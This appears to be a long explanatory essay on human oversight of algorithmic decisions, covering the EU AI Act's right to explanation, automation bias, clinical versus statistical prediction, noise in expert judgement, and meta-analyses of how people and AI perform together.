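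Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product such as a medical device, so a woman whose mammogram was read with such software could not use this right to get an explanation.

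An explanation of the system's role has to include how the overseer used it. Overseers may misremember this, as pilots did in research by Mosier and colleagues. An automatic record of what overseers opened would be better evidence than their memory, though it would not prove that they read and understood it.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. In a commentary, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it exists alongside the equivalent GDPR right. Article 86 fills the gap for decision support in which the decision-maker does not draw strongly on the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

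Article 86 may already be in force. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. Article 26 also does not require deployers to tell people about the system until December 2027, so some people may not know there is a system to ask about.

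### Green's objection

Oversight rules protect people only if the overseers can do what the rules require. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and argued that people have not shown they can do this. He also thinks the rules can do harm by letting an agency use the promise of human oversight to justify a faulty or controversial algorithm. If the algorithm then hurts somebody, the blame can fall on the official who did not override it, even though managers chose the system and a vendor built it.

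Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the proposal before the agency could adopt it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising.

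The evidence on overseers is more mixed than Green's objection suggests. Allegheny's staff caught many scores that a software fault had made too low, and about a tenth of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm. But an agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well, which is a good reason to demand evidence first.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act partly address the point about blame, because they place duties on providers and deployers but not on individual overseers. However, they do not stop an employer from disciplining an overseer, and a doctor can still face a negligence claim under national law.

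### Complaints and tests

Defenders of oversight can reply that having reviewers catch errors on their own is only part of its purpose. A refused applicant who can prove that the bank recorded her income wrongly needs someone with the power to change the decision, even if that person would not have found the mistake without her. An official who has to give reasons can also answer questions in court.

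This reply is strongest where people know about a decision and can dispute it. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are mistaken and one in ten of those 50 applicants complains. Even perfect reviewers would then correct only 5 of the 50 mistakes. A patient can't complain about a tumour if she, the radiologist and the software have all missed it.

Another reply is that a provider or deployer can test oversight before anyone relies on it. Experienced users would judge cases with known answers under a realistic workload, some with the system and some without. The test would count how often they reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Logging what they open and questioning them straight afterwards could help show whether they had checked the evidence and understood it, as in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

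Such a test can take a lot of work. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, users must judge 800 cases to encounter 40 errors. If they catch 24 of those (60%), the true detection rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%, and the uncertainty is greater if only a few people took part. Adding more errors would shorten the test, but might make users more suspicious than they would be at work. A test of a language model would also need repeating whenever the model changed.

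Testing overseers answers Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences. Green would require the evidence before a system is adopted and submit it to public review. Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and outside bodies are involved only for biometric systems. A provider could therefore decide both how to test its overseers and whether they did well enough.

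### When the overseer is responsible

Whether weak automation bias amounts to negligence depends on what evidence the overseer could have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible only if it takes reasonable effort to reach and someone with the overseer's expertise could recognise that it contradicts the advice.

Suppose a credit officer must decide 120 files in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check at most 48 of them. If she follows wrong advice on one of the other 72, the bank is more responsible than she is, because it set the workload. If she had only 30 files and still skipped the checks, it would be much easier to justify calling her negligent.

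Strong automation bias, which means deferring to a system despite knowing of contrary evidence, is harder to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data include too few gig workers, but follows the rating because the software has a good general record. If the decision proves wrong, Jovchevski and colleagues consider it biased, even though the officer had little confidence in his own view.

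A sceptic could argue that it is rational for an unsure person to follow a more accurate system. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach's team, experts adopted AI estimates that contradicted their own in 67 of 560 judgements. The change helped in 29 of these and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but the experts could not have known at the time which changes would help, so the outcome is a poor basis for blame. The loan officer's decision is careless because he disregarded a specific reason to doubt the software in this case, and it would have been just as careless if the applicant had later defaulted.

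Other evidence suggests that people sometimes follow advice against their own judgement. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski's team describes, participants judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect.

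Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias because it interferes with the overseer's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement. They accept that deference can be rational, and that human intervention might even be undesirable, when a system reliably does much better than people on a task that people cannot check. Article 14 still requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system. If overrides usually make its decisions less accurate, that power needs a justification other than accuracy, such as the affected person's right to contest the decision.

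Some overseers defer to software because of their employer or regulator, which Jovchevski and colleagues do not call automation bias. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, may gain a reputation as "overprescribers" and even lose their licences. Training about automation bias would do little for people who already doubt the software. They need to be able to override it without putting their careers at risk.

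## Decisions made by people alone

Laws that require human oversight assume that human judgement is a useful safeguard. Psychologists were comparing professional judgement with simple formulas long before software gave advice. Even without an algorithm, a designer has to settle who decides, who can reverse the decision, how far colleagues should trust each other and what reasons they must give. The right answers depend partly on how good unaided judgement is.

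### People against formulas

In *clinical* prediction, a person combines the facts of a case in their head, while in *statistical* prediction, a fixed rule combines them. The names refer to the method, so an admissions tutor's hunch also counts as clinical. Both methods can use the same facts, which a person may have collected, so comparisons between them test how well people combine information rather than how well they gather it.

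In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between predictions made by clinicians and predictions made by formulas. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl described a study in which 29 clinicians read the personality-test results of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. The clinicians were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

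In another of their examples, an early form of decision support, clinicians tried to detect progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. Experienced clinicians identified 58% of cases correctly, inexperienced ones 63% and a statistical rule 83%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's answer, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%, both still less accurate than the rule alone.

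In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6–16%. Meehl put the clinicians' figure at not more than 5% in a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

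Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) similarly report in *Noise* that formulas beat people in about half of several hundred comparisons and roughly tied with them in the rest. They would count the ties as wins for the formulas too, because a formula is cheaper. That is fair if the formula's inputs are already in a database, but if a psychologist has to interview each patient to get them, most of the cost remains.

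Clinicians should predict better than a formula when they know something important that it lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning will predict better than the formula. The buyers of car parts had this kind of advantage with new products. But people also tend to see exceptions where there are none, which is one reason extra information does not reliably make them more accurate than a formula.

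Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. Doctors use short scoring rules to decide, for instance, who needs a scan, and in the few direct comparisons these rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement. Often the two differ mainly in caution. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease. A rule selects 40 patients for a scan and misses 2 of the 10, while a doctor selects 60 and misses 1. The doctor orders 20 more scans and finds one more case. Whether that is better depends on the harm of a missed case compared with the cost of a scan.

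A formula can also predict better than people and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considered offenders for release after they had served half of their maximum sentence. When John Carroll and colleagues followed up people the board had released, the predictions made at the time of the decision had a correlation of only about 0.06 with what happened. Three facts from the file (the type of offence, the number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still weak. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the board, because it had kept many of the people it thought most dangerous in prison. Those in the sample had all looked fairly safe to the board, so its predictions for them varied little.

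### Bias and noise

People can do worse than a crude formula because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish *bias*, an error that tends in one direction, from *noise*, variation between judgements that should agree. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads four pounds too low, and noisy if it gives different readings when someone steps on it twice.

Decisions can vary widely depending on who makes them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the decisions of American immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian asylum seekers had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Unless the two judges' cases differed enormously, at least one of them was often wrong, whatever the right rate was.

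An organisation can measure its noise in a *noise audit*, in which several professionals independently judge the same few files. Kahneman and colleagues ran two at financial services companies, with about 70 employees in one and 50 in the other. Each employee put a dollar figure on two to four realistic cases. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two, so figures of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5–10%. The average difference was 48% at the first company and 60% at the second. Employees with five or more years on the job disagreed about as much, by 46% and 62%.

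If the figures follow a bell curve, an average difference of 48% between pairs implies a standard deviation of about 43%. On a case worth $100,000, a third of the employees would quote below $57,000 or above $143,000. The company loses the customer when the quote is too high and loses money when it is too low, so these errors do not cancel out.

Executives tend to underestimate how much expert judgements vary. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 senior executives gave a median estimate of 10%, while the real variation can be four or five times that. People rarely see a colleague's answer to a case they have handled themselves, so they have little reason to doubt that their colleagues would agree with them.

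Noise and bias call for different remedies. Suppose three judges independently estimate a risk on a scale of 100 points. Their errors are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average of the three has a standard deviation of 12/√3, or about 7 points. Now suppose an algorithm gives the same answer to the same file every time, but the answer is always 5 points too high. Bias and noise combine as

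average squared error = bias² + noise².

One judge has an average squared error of 144, the panel of three has 48 and the algorithm has 25. A panel would need six independent judges to match the algorithm.

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If each of the three judges tended to be 5 points too high, their average would be too, and its mean squared error would be 73. Averaging also reduces noise less if the judges make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only from 12 for one judge to about 10 for the panel's average.

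The algorithm's lower average error doesn't show whom its errors affect. If it overestimates risk by 5 points and a person counts as high-risk at 30, it will wrongly flag everyone whose true risk is between 25 and 30, in every file and every office. Single judges will make more mistakes, but in both directions. The algorithm's error is much easier to correct, however. Once somebody notices it, subtracting 5 points fixes every future case, while no fixed adjustment can remove a judge's inconsistent errors.

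Real algorithms miss facts that matter only in some cases, so their errors vary from file to file even when the same file always gets the same answer. A language model can give different answers to the same question.

### Tools for better human judgement

A *checklist* is the simplest tool, and it works best where the danger is forgetting a step. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied hospitals in eight cities around the world that adopted a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change when hospitals across Ontario, Canada, adopted such checklists, with deaths going from 0.71% to 0.65%. Both studies compared periods before and after adoption, so other changes could have affected the results. Ontario's surgical death rate was also lower to begin with, and staff can complete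 a checklist without paying attention to it, much as the engineering students did with their readings.

*Structured scoring* tells people which facts to consider and how to combine them. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule", in which the organisation picks six to eight facts that clearly bear on the outcome, gives them equal weight and uses common sense to decide whether each counts for or against a person. A simplified example uses three facts about a loan applicant. Her income is 1 standard deviation above the average applicant's, her savings are 0.5 above, and her number of missed payments is 1.5 above. Missed payments count against her, so her score is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is average. The lender can create this rule without data on who repaid earlier loans.

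Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* showed that even linear models whose weights nobody had optimised could predict numerical outcomes, such as a student's grades, better than intuition. Weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance, so the "best" weights often lose their advantage on new cases. Structure also helps in job interviews. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that scores from structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and scoring, correlate 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

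This kind of scoring rule is a small algorithm. If the loan officer adds up the points and then decides for herself, she is using a paper form of decision support, and all the earlier questions about overrides apply. Kahneman and colleagues want managers to keep the authority to override a rule in clear-cut cases. A clear fact, such as a broken leg, fits that limit better than a vague feeling that this applicant is different.

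*Second opinions* reduce noise as long as they are independent, as in double reading of mammograms. The second person should write down an answer before hearing the first one, because otherwise the second opinion adds little. The main objection is cost, since three judges per file triple the work. An organisation could reserve second opinions for files near the threshold, where a few points change the decision, and for a small random sample of the others, to catch large errors.

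*Appeals* take less work, because a case is reviewed only if somebody objects. But they correct only wrongful refusals. Suppose 200 loan applicants would repay and 200 would not, and an officer judges 30% of each group wrongly. She refuses 60 good applicants and approves 60 bad ones. If everyone she refused appeals to an equally accurate colleague whose errors are unrelated to hers, the colleague approves 42 of the 60 good applicants and 42 of the 140 bad ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 60 to 18 and wrongful approvals rise from 60 to 102, so the total is still 120. Appeals reduce the total only if they bring in new information, such as a corrected record, or if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, as in asylum, appeals may be worthwhile even if the total stays the same.

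Accountability has a mixed record. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. Bail judges who face re-election are in that position, since they can guess what voters want. An employer would do better to ask staff to explain a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well.

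### A colleague's advice and an algorithm's

The doctor in the emergency department could ask a colleague about her feverish patient instead of reading a sepsis score. She would still have to decide whether to follow the advice, but she would have different grounds for deciding.

Control between colleagues depends on rank and procedure. A senior doctor can overrule a junior one, while two radiologists of equal standing need a third to settle their disagreements. Colleagues can also persuade each other with information that a fixed score does not take into account. For example, a doctor may withdraw her concern about a patient's fast pulse when a colleague tells her that he has just run up the stairs, but a sepsis score with no input for exercise will not change.

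Trust in a colleague depends on motive as well as competence. A skilled surgeon who earns money from operations may still recommend too many. Vendors of decision support software also have income to protect, and a hospital may choose an alert threshold with lawsuits in mind. A doctor can often guess a colleague's interests but may never learn who set the threshold.

People judge human advisers partly by reputation, as they judge software by accuracy statistics. In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. People responded similarly to an algorithm's mistakes in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people give their own opinions more weight than an adviser's. They think this is because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

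This discounting does more harm when the adviser is much better than the person being advised, as a good algorithm often is. In one of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people moved 30% of the way towards an estimate that they thought came from other people. Suppose someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 12 points does the same with an adviser who is equally good and makes unrelated errors. Her standard deviation falls to 9.1, close to the 8.5 she would get by moving halfway, the best policy here. If the adviser's errors instead have a standard deviation of only 4 points, moving 30% of the way gives 8.5, while the best policy, moving 90% of the way, gives 3.8.

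A hospital can measure an algorithm's reliability before anyone relies on it. If the algorithm is right on 80% of 1,000 past cases, its true accuracy on such cases is probably within 2.5 percentage points of that. A new colleague might share only 40 cases with a doctor in the colleague's first year, and the same 80% would then be uncertain by about 12 points either way. But the algorithm's measured accuracy is a good guide only if future cases resemble the past ones, which they did not for the bone X-ray model that did badly at an Australian hospital.

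Doctors also know what mistakes their colleagues tend to make. They expect a tired registrar to skip a question or a specialist to overdiagnose conditions from her own speciality. Few would expect software to diagnose lung disease from low bone density, as the biased model in Jabbour's study did.

When many people use the same software, its mistakes recur in many places. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good borrower who applies to three of them has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If all ten banks use the same score, she has a 10% chance, because if one bank refuses her, the others will too. Human loan officers' mistakes are not fully independent either, since officers may share prejudices or read the same faulty credit record. But inconsistency between loan officers, though unfair to individuals, gives some wrongly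 refused borrowers a chance of approval elsewhere.

A colleague can answer questions about her reasons, and she shares responsibility for the outcome. If she recommended waiting and the patient deteriorated, she too would have to account for her advice. Her explanation may still be wrong, because people often don't know what influenced them. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared, for example, believed what they reported.

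A person's reasons are easier to ask for than an algorithm's, but harder to check. An auditor can change the postcode in a file, run the algorithm again and see whether the score changes. This test doesn't work on a single loan officer, who will remember the first file. A bank can only send the two versions to different officers and compare averages, which shows how the postcode affects the group's decisions but not whether it affected any particular one.

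### The same advice under two labels

All these differences could matter less than whether the advice is labelled as an algorithm's. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its supposed source. Companies also choose how to present their advice. Logg and colleagues note that the clothing service Stitch Fix combines algorithms with human judgement to choose its recommendations, but puts a personal note from a stylist in each parcel to direct customers' attention to the human part.

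In experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people are more likely to follow a prediction when told it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence in the file. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

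The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, wherever they believed the prediction came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. For an agency that counts on its officials to correct biased scores, this is more worrying than simple over-reliance, because officials may correct scores mainly for people they already favour. The pattern did not recur in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

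These experiments come close to providing the comparison missing from Skitka's cockpit study, a group that received the same wrong advice from a person. They suggest that part of what looks like automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants read a written case at their own pace with no second task, whereas distraction seems to be an important cause of errors in a cockpit. Failing to find a difference also does not prove that there is none, and the label did seem to matter in Klingbeil's cooperation game.

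The label's effect can also depend on what the advice recommends. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, experts evaluated investments with advice from an AI or a human. AI advice in favour of investing had no significant effect on their evaluations. The experts believed that a sound case for investing required *tacit* knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to put into words, and that an AI could not use it effectively. AI advice to invest prompted them to examine the investment for themselves, and they often disagreed with the advice. They were more willing to accept AI advice against investing, and human advice did not produce this asymmetry. Averaging the results for both recommendations would have suggested only a mild aversion to AI.

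Results also depend on whether participants have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. A survey of bystanders therefore poorly predicts how a doctor will respond to an alert.

### What an algorithm adds

A hospital that adds an algorithm wants to know whether its doctors will do better than before, and better than the algorithm would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

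Both reviews use *Hedges' g*, which makes different experiments comparable. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of nearly 4 points. With that g, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would score higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time.

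| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes | 370 for both comparisons | 1,955 for augmentation, 171 for synergy |

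(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The two reviews share almost no experiments, so the update is a real replication. Their intervals overlap widely, so the update does not show that synergy has got worse. Researchers seldom test for synergy, as only 54 of the 451 experiments on augmentation could be used to measure it. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to what the AI could do alone.

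In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the advice is wrong.

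Augmentation without synergy can arise even if nobody misuses the advice, because people may just give it the wrong weight. The judges with a standard deviation of 12 points and the algorithm that is always 5 points too high show how:

| Who makes the estimate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| One judge | 12.0 |
| Three judges, averaged | 6.9 |
| The algorithm | 5.0 |
| One judge and the algorithm, averaged | 6.5 |
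| One judge (15% weight) and the algorithm (85%) | 4.6 |
| Three judges, averaged, then averaged with the algorithm | 4.3 |

(Typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

A judge who averages her estimate with the algorithm's nearly halves her error but still does worse than the algorithm alone. She would do slightly better than the algorithm if she gave her own estimate a weight of only 15%, but few people would give themselves so little weight. The combined estimate of three judges is accurate enough to deserve the same weight as the algorithm's. Better human procedures can therefore improve decisions made with an algorithm, as well as provide an alternative to using one.

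### A review run by AI

An unusual weakness of the update is that AI did most of the work. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, screened 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

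Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not establish accuracy. They also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up to about a tenth of all papers could still contain them. Wrongly excluded papers are harder to find than wrong numbers, because a reader can check a number against a listed paper but would have to search for a missing one.

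Other problems would affect a review by people too. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.53 may be too high. Removing outlying experiments changed the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero, so the direction of the loss is fairly certain even though its exact size is not.

### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. For most of the decisions studied, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this could easily be chance.

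In the 2026 update, which has more evidence, experiments that divided the work in some way showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results on synergy (p = 0.031). The synergy result is fragile because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction for only two tests would require a p-value below 0.025. Researchers may also have divided the work mainly in tasks that suit it. The merchants who adjusted only the demand forecasts are an encouraging example from outside these reviews.

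The update also links explanations to larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect. This comparison is between different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the direct comparisons Haag pooled, which showed only a small gain.

In these experiments, the person working alone usually has no checklist, scoring rule or second opinion. The gains of 0.64 and 0.53 therefore probably overstate what an algorithm would add to a well-designed human system. A fairer experiment would spend the same money on each side, for instance by comparing a doctor with software to a doctor with ten minutes of a colleague's time. The MASAI trial in breast screening has come closest to this by comparing its software with double reading.
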